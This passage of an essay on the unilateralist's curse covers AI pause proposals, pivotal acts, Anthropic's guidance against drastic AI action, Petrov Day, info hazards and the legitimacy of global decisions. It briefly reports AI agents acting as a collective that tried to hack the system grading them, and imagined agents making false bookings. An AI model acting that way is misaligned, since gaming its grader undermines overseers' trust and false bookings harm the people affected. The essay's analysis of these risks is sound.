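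Amodei wants the law to go further. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he proposes that all leading developers face a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. He would also let authorities stop a company from training or releasing a model that failed to meet safety standards. If all leading developers had to follow the same rule, none would lose ground to the others by waiting or have to guess what they were doing.

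Outsiders can't easily confirm the six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates, and that it alone will decide when the safety work is good enough. The company released new versions of two models ten days before it listed its shares on 19 November. But it had already mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

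OpenAI published its own statement on the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and it said the pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI now proposes limits on how much more intelligent than people AI systems may become. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability. OpenAI suggests defining the levels using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

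A shared measure would make it harder for a company to persuade itself that its model was still below the limit. But perplexity measures a model's ability rather than its danger, so people would still have to decide where to set the limits. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders do not think this decision belongs to the developers alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still opposes a complete halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi asks him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If he would support one on those terms, the obstacle is coordination, and better monitoring would help. Otherwise, he and his critics disagree about the value of continuing,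 and a treaty mechanism would not resolve that disagreement.

### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, gives a far more drastic answer to the race in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that no single group can make the world safe by refusing to build a dangerous system, because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge spreads, so several other groups could build one within a few years. He concludes that the first group to control a powerful system would have to use it for a *pivotal act*, one large step that prevents anyone else from building a system that kills everyone.

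His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI. He uses it to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be, and doesn't recommend this particular act. He also thinks any act strong enough to work would be too powerful to be safe, and he is very doubtful that anyone will learn to control such a system in time. His argument therefore describes how hard the problem is more than it offers a plan for an existing company.

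The AI researcher Andrew Critch replied to this way of thinking in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argues that the intention does harm long before anyone can carry it out. If a company plans to shut down every other AI project by force, its rivals and their governments have reason to distrust it, race against it or attack it. The plan also makes it harder for the company's own staff to trust one another. In *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* (2022), he accepts that humanity may need to change course but argues that many people and institutions could do this in a series of steps. For instance, developers could demonstrate a danger, and governments could then agree to control the supply of chips.

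A pivotal act would be an extreme unilateralist situation. If several groups could carry one out, the first to act would probably be the one most convinced that disaster was near and that its own system was under control. An error on either point could be catastrophic, and secrecy would prevent outsiders from correcting it. Each group would also have reason to act first. Even if the act succeeded, a few people would have overridden every government without consulting anyone.

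Yudkowsky's strongest reply is that a deadly system could arrive before governments agree on anything, in which case a shared process would fail too and nobody would get a second attempt. Critch's case therefore depends on institutions acting quickly enough. The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Rival companies publicly asked for shared limits, but the American president and the Chinese press rejected the idea.

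The companies reject the role of a single rescuer, at least in public. Amodei writes that by a "race to the top" he doesn't mean hurrying to finish a safe system before others finish an unsafe one. Altman warned in September of power concentrating in one person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

### When the actor is an AI system

AI systems that can use computers and carry out long tasks can also take steps that nobody has approved. Anthropic's *constitution* for Claude describes the character and behaviour the company tries to give its models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid drastic independent action, even when it seems justified. If Claude concludes that something is wrong, it should raise concerns or decline to continue rather than intervene more forcefully.

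Anthropic's reasons closely resemble the case against naive actors. A model often knows little about the wider situation and can't check what people tell it or take a few days to consult colleagues. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. A series of plausible steps can lead it to a conclusion that would be dangerous to act on.

For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to treat unauthorised leaks about human wrongdoing as essentially ruled out. Under this rule, an AI system in Ellsberg's position could refuse to work on the war but could not give the Pentagon Papers to a newspaper. The rule will sometimes prevent a disclosure that would have done good. Anthropic accepts this because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough, and because society has no established way of handling such disclosures by AI systems.

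The constitution also limits obedience. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, who could refuse. AI systems could remove that check by doing the same work. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. In judging legitimacy, Claude is to consider whether the process is fair and whether the people gaining power remain accountable and act openly.

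An AI model's refusal is a kind of veto, so it can also be mistaken. But a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken intervention, because people can still do the work themselves or use another system. This becomes less true as they depend on one model for more of their work.

AI systems that each behave well may still produce bad outcomes when many of them interact. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing AI reservation systems that make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system does what its designers asked, but tables are left empty and hundreds of people are unable to eat.

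Asking many copies of one model offers little protection against mistakes. The copies have the same weights, so they tend to make the same errors, as Anthropic notes in its constitution for Claude. Averaging n estimates whose errors have correlation c is as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, a thousand copies are about as accurate as 1.1 independent judges.

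Suppose each copy would wrongly approve a harmful initiative 16% of the time, as in the basic model, and the correlation between copies is 0.9. A majority of the thousand copies would approve it about 15% of the time. If any one copy could act alone, the initiative would go ahead about half the time, because with so many copies, even small differences make it likely that one will be unusually optimistic. A vote among the copies therefore barely reduces the risk, while the curse roughly triples it if each can act alone.

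AI agents can also act together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. A developer who wants an independent second opinion therefore needs reviewers that the agents can't influence, preferably people or models with different training.

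## A rule kept by a small community

Effective altruists, members of a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, have applied the unilateralist's curse to their own conduct. Researchers on *existential risk*, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects, have done the same. Both groups expect anyone planning an action with wide consequences to ask colleagues first, to be wary of revealing what others have kept quiet, and to treat even one objection as a warning.

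*Unilateralist's curse*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, suggests that a group set up a procedure for deciding together, talk before anyone acts, or adopt a norm of deferring to other members' beliefs or actions. Deferring to their beliefs goes further than the principle of conformity, which leaves people free to disagree.

Members also advise one another to find out why nobody has acted yet. Others may have decided that the step is harmful, never thought of it, or approved of it but been busy with something else. Only a considered decision against the step is evidence that it is a bad idea.

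### Guidance on dangerous information

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish wrote a guide to biological information hazards for the same forum. They distinguish malicious readers from careless ones, and general ideas from the details needed to carry them out. Even a passing remark can do harm if, for example, a careful researcher mentions a line of work she dropped because it was too dangerous and an overoptimistic colleague takes it up.

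One of the paper's real cases also involves rabbits. Australia controlled them with the virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, and organisations in New Zealand asked their government to approve it too. The government refused, but in 1997 the disease began to spread there anyway. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled in the virus and released it. The farmers presumably wanted fewer rabbits on their own land, so this may not have been an honest mistake about the common good. Asking other farmers might not have helped, since they had the same problem.

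Crawford and her co-authors are just as worried about secrecy. They complain that "the cry of 'Info hazard!' shuts down discussion by fiat", because the objector can claim that the reasons are too dangerous to share. Secrecy also stops outsiders from noticing risky work. Pollack, for example, objected to Berg's tumour-virus experiment after a graduate student from Berg's laboratory talked about the plan. Crawford and colleagues recommend weighing what malicious or careless people could do with the information against its value to people working on defences. Sometimes telling one key researcher achieves most of the benefit with little of the risk.

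In a reply, Gregory Lewis, who had written about horsepox, agreed that consulting someone else can be worthwhile, and offered to be that person. But he denied that information hazards were usually the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity is a mature field with powerful interests and political sensitivities, and inexperienced newcomers can easily alienate the experts whose support they need. This is a good reason to consult people, but it concerns the movement's reputation and influence more than the curse. One of the guide's authors answered that discussions of disease had repeatedly ended early in effective altruist circles, and that many people there understood the idea of an information hazard better than the biology.

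Another commenter pointed out that science-fiction writers, many of them with scientific training, describe possible attacks openly. A community's restraint binds only its members. Suppose 20 people could each reveal something worth −1, and ten of them belong to a community that never would. If the other ten are naive actors, the chance that somebody reveals it is still 82%, compared with 97% if all 20 were naive.

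### Petrov Day

LessWrong's organisers have turned the rule into a yearly exercise. According to LessWrong's *Petrov Day*, the site has marked 26 September since 2019 by giving users a way to take down its front page for 24 hours. The date is the anniversary of Stanislav Petrov's decision to treat a missile warning as a false alarm. In the early versions, any one person with a code could act alone, and the organisers hoped that nobody would.

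| Year | Who could act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 LessWrong users | Nobody did |
| 2020 | 270 LessWrong users | Someone tricked one of them, and the page went down |
| 2021 | 100 users each from LessWrong and the EA Forum | Nobody did |
| 2022 | Any user with enough points, the number needed falling during the day | The page went down twice, the first time because of a bug |
| 2023 | Users who answered a poll | At least one made a choice for everyone |

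Pace (2020) explains in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* that each code was personal, so the organisers could name whoever used it. That year a user called Chris Leong received a message from "petrov_day_admin_account" claiming that the site would go down unless at least five selected users entered their codes within half an hour. Leong entered his within eight minutes, and the front page disappeared.

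Leong was trying to keep the site up. His mistake was to trust the message, not to overestimate the value of taking the site down. One commenter observed that 270 people had direct access to the button and the entire world had indirect access through them. There were therefore more possible actors than people with codes.

In 2021 some users of the EA Forum and LessWrong were emailed codes that could take down the other group's site. Neither site went down, but Ruby's *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) reports that only 70 of the EA Forum's recipients and 30 of LessWrong's opened the email. The other hundred may not have known that they had a choice. A commenter on *Honoring Petrov Day on the EA Forum* (2021) had pressed the button to see what it looked like, without intending to enter a code.

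The 2022 version let people act anonymously. Users qualified through *karma*, the points they receive when others vote for their posts and comments. The page first went down because a programming error had let users with no karma press the button. It went down again once users with 200 points could press it. In a comment on Ruby's *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2022), one user said he and a friend had fully intended to press the button but lost interest after the false alarm.

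In 2023 the organisers asked users which of four virtues mattered most on Petrov Day. The options included avoiding actions that endanger civilisation and resisting social pressure. According to *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (2024), people who answered received a message saying that their virtue was in the minority but that they could choose next year's virtue for everyone by clicking a link. At least one person clicked the link. In 2024 the organisers staged a "scenario" instead.

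### How little the game can show

The success in 2019 and the failure in 2020 are compatible with users being equally reliable in both years. If each person with a code had a 0.5% chance of using it, all 125 people in 2019 would hold back 53% of the time, but all 270 in 2020 would do so only 26% of the time.

The 2021 result is also weak evidence of safety. If each of the 100 people who opened the email had had a 3% chance of using the code, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance that nobody used it. A 3% risk per person would be intolerable if the button did anything terrible.

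The 2022 event is equally weak evidence that users with more karma are more trustworthy. Only 271 people with at least 300 karma visited the front page that day. Martin Randall, a participant, pointed out that one of them could have waited until less established users qualified, either to avoid suspicion or to shorten the disruption. It was also the middle of the night in Europe when the threshold reached 300.

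The stakes were low, and all the social pressure was against pressing the button. Ruby acknowledges that pressing it could damage someone's job prospects, because people in these circles treat the ritual as a test of character. A participant in *How would you run the Petrov Day game* didn't feel that holding back under such conditions showed that anyone was trustworthy. Critics of the 2021 exercise added that Petrov had resisted pressure from the people around him, while the game rewarded people for doing as they were told.

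In reply, Ruby suggested that people should trust their own judgement when refusing to do something destructive, but not rely on it alone when doing something destructive. Petrov passes this test, but the principle of conformity does not exempt refusals.

The organisers had also chosen the ritual, decided what pressing the button would mean, and sent codes to people who had not volunteered, all without asking anyone. Someone who objected had no good option, because holding back looked like support and pressing the button invited punishment. Ruby accepted most of this criticism and apologised, but defended the team's decision to try something ambitious without first seeking agreement. Ruby thought people should not take irreversible, destructive steps on their own authority, but that a rule against all unilateral action would be "no good".

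### When a warning becomes a veto

A single objection can be a reason to reconsider a plan or a reason to stop. Suppose someone has a plan worth +1 and asks four colleagues, whose errors are independent and the same size as those of the actors in the basic model. At least one colleague would wrongly object about half the time, so if she stopped at the first objection, she would abandon about half of such plans. If she stopped only when two or more objected, she would abandon 12% of them, and her colleagues would still let through a plan worth −1 only about 1% of the time.

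Somebody in a large group will almost always object, so a single objection means less when an actor consults more people. An actor who consults widely, as the community recommends, therefore needs to know how many people objected and why.

Zack M. Davis, who wrote *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, also suspected that the people he had seen cite the curse to justify censorship were sometimes protecting an interest group's power. He offered no evidence for this and allowed that he might be "uniquely paranoid". But his argument about a review board where any one member can block a post doesn't depend on motives, because an honest reviewer who overestimates the danger will block the post too.

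Commenters replied that the reviewers could take a vote. Davis himself suggested letting people publish and relying on other users to vote harmful posts down. Downvoting works if the harm builds up slowly and most readers can recognise it. It does little once someone's home address has appeared online, or when only experts can see the danger. Those experts have to explain their concern to the voters, which can look to outsiders like another attempt to silence the author.

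### Asking people who think alike

Voting removes one person's veto, but it doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose the errors of five colleagues have a correlation of 0.8 because they have read the same books and learned from the same people. Their average opinion is then about as accurate as that of 1.2 independent judges, and adding more such colleagues can never raise that figure above 1.25. Adding one equally accurate outsider to the original five raises it to about 2.2, if the outsider's errors are independent and each opinion gets its proper weight.

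Secrecy makes this problem worse. People who worry about spreading a dangerous idea prefer to consult someone they already trust, who is likely to share their assumptions, so those best placed to notice a shared mistake may never hear about the decision.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that researchers of existential risk share a bias of this kind, in their values as well as their forecasts. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and colleagues had written about the curse, and Luke Kemp worked at a similar centre in Cambridge. They call the field's dominant outlook the *techno-utopian approach*, which combines three views. *Transhumanism* sees value in humans developing beyond their present form. *Total utilitarianism* aims for the greatest total wellbeing, and so favours adding happy people. *Strong longtermism* holds that in some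 situations people should choose whatever is best for the far future.

One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is a world in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both this and extinction in a nuclear war as existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this strange. If they are right, a researcher could ask every colleague about a risky technology and hear only from people who think doing without it would be a disaster.

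Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are uncommon comes more from particular groups than from the public. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. Of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. This figure describes the association's members, not how many other people agree with it. Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody knows how many do, and that an unpopular view may still be correct. Their argument is based on the danger of letting a small group with unusual values choose which risks everyone should run.

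They also noticed that the field was more willing to stop dangerous biological research than AI research, and suggested that this might be because AI is central to the future the field hopes for. They wrote this before the 2026 calls to slow AI down. They would like researchers with different values and backgrounds to join the field, and ordinary citizens to judge its policy proposals.

### The dispute over publication

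Cremer's forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* gives her account of what happened before the paper was published. More than 20 people reviewed it, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they expected scepticism. The published version was the 28th. Cremer writes that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. By her account, some reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders, after telling them that the community welcomed criticism. Others thanked them privately but did not want their names connected with the arguments.

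These are her claims, and she names none of the people involved. She says she doesn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. Several people who decided on grants replied that the fears were unjustified. One said he would not hold such criticism against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had given the warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer and Kemp, that foundation had given $196 million to work on risks from AI and $99 million to biosecurity by December 2021. The head of a separate fund said it was interested in paying for critiques.

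The replies are good evidence of what these funders intended, but researchers may still fear being refused funding and never learning the real reason. A funder can therefore have something like a veto without using it, because people drop their plans in advance.

Other commenters thought the paper had met resistance because it was poorly argued. One said that it covered too much, asserted many points without defending them, and ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a say in democratic decisions. This commenter also asked what trying to prevent publication had actually involved, and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw funding. Another objected to the suggestion that a future without industry might be acceptable, because it could bring very high rates of child death.

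Cremer and Kemp could look like unilateralists themselves, because they consulted widely and then published over some reviewers' objections. But objections based on fear of funders were not evidence that the paper would do harm, and with more than 20 reviewers, somebody was likely to object to even a very good paper. One of the funders who replied saw no risk that should have made Cremer and Kemp consider withholding it. Critics could also answer the paper in public, which nobody can do with a released virus.

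The thread then turned to what funders owe people they disagree with. One commenter argued that funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of false arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Others found this alarming and wanted bad ideas met only with counterarguments. A third view was that counterarguments might be enough against bad arguments but not against instructions, such as how to make a biological weapon.

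Cremer proposed breaking up the large funding bodies. As with adding naive actors in the basic model, having more independent funders would make good projects more likely to get funded, but also harmful ones.

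## Who has the right to decide for humanity

Removing the unilateralist's curse is not enough to make a decision legitimate. If the tallest of five actors always decides, the group no longer acts too often, but people outside the group have no reason to accept the result.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes between an institution having the right to rule and people merely believing that it does. If it has the right, people have *content-independent* reasons to follow its rules, meaning reasons that hold whatever they think of a particular rule. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules has such a reason. Five virologists who agreed beforehand to let the tallest decide would have one too, but their agreement would not give one to the people who might die in the resulting epidemic, who had no part in it.

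Removing the curse isn't necessary for legitimacy either. A country with a free press lets citizens publish almost anything, knowing that someone will occasionally publish something harmful. Its people may prefer this to letting an official decide what they can read. If they chose the rule through a fair political process, they have accepted the harm the curse may cause, and a publisher has the right to act alone. But the permission covers only the community that gave it, so Americans can accept the dangers of a free press for themselves but not for Kenyans.

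### Choosing the voters

In the example from Bostrom and colleagues, three people can carry out an initiative and two of them favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed. Even someone who cares only about accuracy should give weight to the judgment of those millions. If each of the three is right 84% of the time, as in the basic model, and good and bad initiatives are equally common, a two-to-one vote makes the odds about 5.3 to 1 that the initiative is good. If each outsider is right only 51% of the time and they judge independently, 42 more opponents than supporters among them are enough to outweigh that vote and make the initiative more likely bad than good.

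However, millions of independent people who were each right only 51% of the time would split almost evenly. If nearly all of them oppose the initiative, they may be much better judges than that, or they may have relied on the same source, which would make their opposition weaker evidence. Alternatively, the initiative may be bad for them in particular. In that case, the two supporters may have judged their own interests correctly, but they would be gaining at the millions' expense.

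If only competent people can vote, someone has to decide who is competent. If the three capable actors set the test, they can exclude their critics. Expertise also covers only part of the question. *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020) argues that experts are better suited to questions with clear answers, and political representatives to questions of judgement and trade-offs. A virologist may know best how likely a virus is to escape, but this doesn't qualify her to decide how many deaths a new treatment is worth.

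Letting only capable actors vote also favours supporters of the initiative, as it would with geoengineering. Suppose that 20 nations consider developing a technology whose use would be worth −1. On average, about three of them wrongly judge it beneficial and develop it. If nobody changes their mind, the three capable nations would vote unanimously to use it, while all 20 would vote 17 to 3 against.

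Bostrom and colleagues also consider a group of five nations in which four will respect a majority vote and the fifth will go ahead if it favours the initiative, whatever the result. In the basic model, excluding the fifth nation from the vote doesn't change the risk. If it favours the initiative, it acts anyway. If it is opposed, the initiative needs three of the other four votes whether or not the fifth nation takes part (counting a tie as a rejection). The case for excluding it therefore depends on fairness and on encouraging nations to comply.

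Bostrom and colleagues note that the people able to act are often relatively easy to identify, which is a practical reason for choosing them. They aren't always easy to identify, though. Experts disagreed, for example, about how many people could have made horsepox.

### Everyone affected

The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. On this view, the millions of people affected by a decision should make it.

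The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision can be circular. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who can vote. For example, if a country votes against releasing a gene drive, its neighbours may be unaffected and seem to have had no claim to a vote, but if it votes in favour, they should have had one. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. In everyday politics, this comes close to giving the whole world a vote on everything. It is less of a problem for a virus that could cause a pandemic, because the danger extends to everyone.

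Supporters of the principle also disagree about how much influence each person should have. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö contrasts giving everyone an equal chance to take part with giving people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose a cooling programme would lower the wellbeing of 1,000 farmers by 100 units each and raise that of 10,000 other people by one unit each. It would pass by 10,000 votes to 1,000 if everyone had an equal vote, but fail by 100,000 to 10,000 if votes were weighted by stakes. Weighting votes protects minorities with a lot to lose, but somebody has to measure the stakes, and people have good reason to exaggerate theirs.

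The main alternative is to give a vote to everyone who is subject to the law in question. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find problems even with the most credible version of this idea. The idea also doesn't fit many unilateralist situations. A scientist who publishes instructions for making a virus makes no law and gives no orders, so nobody is legally subject to her decision, even if many people die because of it.

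### Consent to a risk

A stricter view is that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without their consent. This would explain why the millions can complain even if the initiative turns out well, since the three risked other people's lives.

Taken literally, however, the rule gives everyone on earth a veto, which creates an enormous spoiler case. If only one person in a million wrongly objected to a safe and useful initiative, about 8,000 people could each block it. A weaker rule requires only that reasonable, well-informed people would accept the action. This removes the veto, but it lets the person who wants to act imagine their answer, which is also the weakness of Ellsberg's imagined vote.

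Governments could consent on behalf of their citizens, but Buchanan and Keohane argue that this isn't enough. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights, so they have no legitimacy to confer. Weak democracies may agree only because staying out would hurt them too much, as with membership of the World Trade Organization. Even in a strong democracy, voters have little influence over what officials do in their name, and even less over an international body to which their government has delegated power. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners.

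Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. They don't require every state to consent, because this would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". A single democracy can't always withhold legitimacy either. If it is fighting an unjust war, its objection doesn't discredit an institution set up to prevent such wars.

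### Institutions without a world democracy

Buchanan and Keohane think it is too demanding, for now, to require that a worldwide democracy make decisions for humanity, because there is no global political structure to support one and no worldwide public that regularly debates shared problems. They also warn against demanding that an institution be fully just before anyone supports it, because people disagree about justice and need working institutions to make progress towards it.

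Their alternative, the *Complex Standard*, has three parts:

- The institution has the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies.
- It doesn't persist in violating basic human rights, it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and its conduct broadly matches its stated goals and procedures.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, and they can challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers for its actions.

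Giving information to outsiders matters partly because they often can't check an institution's conduct directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The institution also has to answer to the right people. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors, which doesn't ensure that it listens to the people its rules affect.

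Letting the tallest person decide fails this test wherever a vote is possible, because a vote does much better and outsiders can't challenge anyone's height. The 1975 Asilomar conference comes closer to passing, because journalists attended and scientists later revised its rules, but the public could not effectively challenge whom the organisers invited or what they put on the agenda.

Openness is harder to achieve when the information is dangerous. Buchanan and Keohane favour a strong presumption of transparency, arguing that more public discussion can correct the harm from too much transparency. But discussion can't correct the harm from publishing instructions for making a virus. An institution could keep the instructions secret but publish its rules, its members' interests and its general reasons for a decision. The agencies that reviewed the horsepox paper could have explained how they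 weighed the risks without making the virus any easier to copy.

The standard is meant for lasting institutions, so it doesn't directly cover when an individual may act. But Buchanan and Keohane also criticise "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution must do something just because it has the means and nobody else is doing it. Someone who finds that she alone can carry out an initiative may be tempted to make the same mistake and conclude that the task is hers because she is able to do it.

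### Authority from good results

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and didn't come from a fair agreement. If results can justify authority, a small group that is better at preventing catastrophe might have a claim to rule.

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons develop a cautious version of this idea from the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. He argued that they would insist on democracy, with equal rights to vote and hold office. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also care a great deal about preventing human extinction or permanent oppression, and that democracy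 may not be the best way to prevent them.

Some argue that voters and politicians are likely to neglect existential risks, most of which are distant, unlikely or hard to understand. They give three main reasons. Voters have little incentive to learn about politics, because this takes time and a single vote rarely matters. For similar reasons, voters have little incentive to correct their irrational political beliefs. And politicians who want to be re-elected favour policies with quick, visible benefits.

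Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know of a better system. They compare the choice of system to betting on a series of races after seeing only one of the horses, which is limping with three legs in casts. The other horses could be worse, but there is reason to doubt that this one will win every race. They therefore want to allow experiments with other systems, such as giving more power to well-informed people or choosing lawmakers by lot, as long as these systems protect people's other basic liberties. They consider existential risk a significant reason against requiring democracy, but not necessarily a decisive one, because they leave aside other arguments for democracy, such as its importance to people's self-respect.

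The three capable actors have no right to overrule the millions, even if their judgement is correct. Porter and Gibbons discuss which political systems a just society could adopt, not whether someone with good judgement may take power. The experiments would also be hard to learn from, since we can't wait for human extinction to find out which system failed. They suggest instead assessing how well a system promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general.

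The experiments could also make the curse worse. If 20 countries try different systems and each can release a dangerous technology, the world's safety depends on the least careful of them. Countries could experiment fairly safely with local matters, but they would still need a shared way of deciding about technologies that endanger everyone.

### People who don't exist yet

Future people may have the most to lose from an irreversible mistake, but they can't vote or consent. The all-affected principle seems to include them, especially in Goodin's broad version, so someone would have to vote on their behalf. Future people could never tell these representatives what they wanted or remove the bad ones. If 100 billion future people each had a vote, their representatives would hold about 93% of the total and could outvote everyone alive, which would again leave a small group deciding for humanity.

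The principle is even harder to apply to extinction. If an initiative kills everyone, later generations are never born, and it is unclear whether a decision can affect people who never exist. A rule based on actual consent would forbid every serious long-term risk if it counted future people, because they cannot consent. If it left them out, the living could agree to ruin the planet for their descendants.

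Buchanan and Keohane mention future people only briefly, when they write that all human beings have a basic interest in physical security "regardless of where or when they exist". Their standard also gives later generations some indirect protection, because it requires institutions to remain open to revision. An irreversible initiative removes the chance to revise, so the standard seems to require a stronger justification for it.

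Porter and Gibbons give future people a more central place. In Rawls's thought experiment, people don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Future people's interests then count without anybody voting for them. But the living still have to work out what those interests are. If the people doing this share an unusual vision of the future, as Cremer and Kemp fear, they may mistake it for what future people would want.

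### Whether doing nothing also decides for everyone

Someone who wants to act alone can argue that holding back is also a decision that affects other people. If a scientist delays publishing a cure, the patients who die in the meantime didn't consent to the delay.

One person's restraint usually settles much less than one person's action. In an ordinary unilateralist situation, others can still go ahead, and the person who held back can change her mind. In a spoiler case, however, one party's refusal can settle the matter for everyone. A country that blocks a treaty imposes the result on others and owes them a justification, just as it would if it had acted alone.

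Stopping others requires authority that holding back does not. A laboratory needs nobody's permission to leave an experiment undone, but a government that bans the experiment everywhere is using power over other people. A pause can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If the people who impose it set a review date, those who want to go ahead get a fresh decision and have less reason to break the pause.

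### When an emergency excuses acting alone

Suppose a laboratory worker learns that a deadly virus has escaped, and her managers order her to stay silent. She would be right to warn the neighbours, because they could catch the virus before any authority had time to meet, and they could protect themselves if they knew. Officials could also check her claim and correct it if she were wrong. Giving the warning doesn't give her any lasting authority, so once public health officials can take over, she should leave further decisions to them and be prepared to explain what she did.

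Buchanan and Keohane make a similar allowance for institutions. An institution that fails part of their standard may still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it has the resources and will to correct its failings. The allowance depends on how bad the alternatives are, so an institution can't keep relying on it after a better alternative becomes available.

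The curse also applies to an exception for emergencies, because people can wrongly believe there is an emergency. If each of 20 people has an independent 2% chance of making this mistake, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them will. Rotblat, for example, later thought he had overestimated the danger that led him to speak, but he couldn't end the bomb project by leaving it. Anyone relying on the exception should therefore seek confirmation from someone with different information, if there is time, and choose the step that is easiest to reverse.

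Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn about treating humanity's survival as a security problem. Governments have often used threats to national survival to justify exceptional measures. Such threats are usually direct and close, but risks may be uncertain and distant, so if every risk to humanity's future justified emergency powers, the emergency might never end. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would then pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

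A pivotal act to stop every other AI project would be an extreme use of the argument that an emergency justifies acting without consulting others. But a group that had prepared such an act for years could hardly claim it had no time to consult anyone.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wrote *The Progressive*'s 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb, though Bostrom and colleagues credit it to the magazine's staff. Time's *Explosion over data in "The H-Bomb Secret"* reported that he had visited several federal nuclear facilities with the government's cooperation, and put the magazine's circulation at 40,000. According to IRE, an American organisation for investigative journalists, Morland argued that secrecy hid the weapons from the American public, not from foreign spies.

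On 2 March, officials from the US Departments of Energy and Justice met the editors and told them that the article contained "restricted data", according to *The H-Bomb Case*. A week later, a judge temporarily blocked publication, relying partly on a statement by Hans Bethe, one of the century's leading physicists. But Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore Laboratory, became the magazine's main witness. Leaving the decision to competent people would not have settled the matter, because the judge would still have had to choose which physicist to believe.

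The court order lasted about six months. In the meantime, other people published the relevant technical details, and the government dropped the case. The article appeared that autumn. *The Progressive* had argued its case in court and waited while the order was in force, so it had not simply ignored everyone else. But the court had no power over foreign publishers and couldn't watch every American one, so the people most willing to publish still determined the outcome.

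The rival theories give the magazine only partial support. A vote among the four governments thought to know the secret would have gone against publication, but those governments had built the bomb and had an interest in controlling information about it. A vote among everyone affected would have included people all over the world, whom neither the governments nor the magazine had asked, since more countries with hydrogen bombs would have endangered them too. American law could give Morland a right to publish with respect to other Americans, but it couldn't give him other countries' consent to the risk.

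Buchanan and Keohane's standard offers the best defence of the magazine. It relies on outsiders, such as journalists and campaign groups, to collect information that institutions would rather hide. The public needs to know something about nuclear weapons to hold anyone to account for them, but people can judge how many bombs their government builds, what they cost and when it might use them without knowing how to make one. Morland disagreed, and he gives the article's title as "The H-Bomb Secret, to Know How is to Ask Why". His argument justifies publishing some technical detail if officials are using secrecy to avoid questions about policy, but it doesn't show that readers needed to know how the bomb works.

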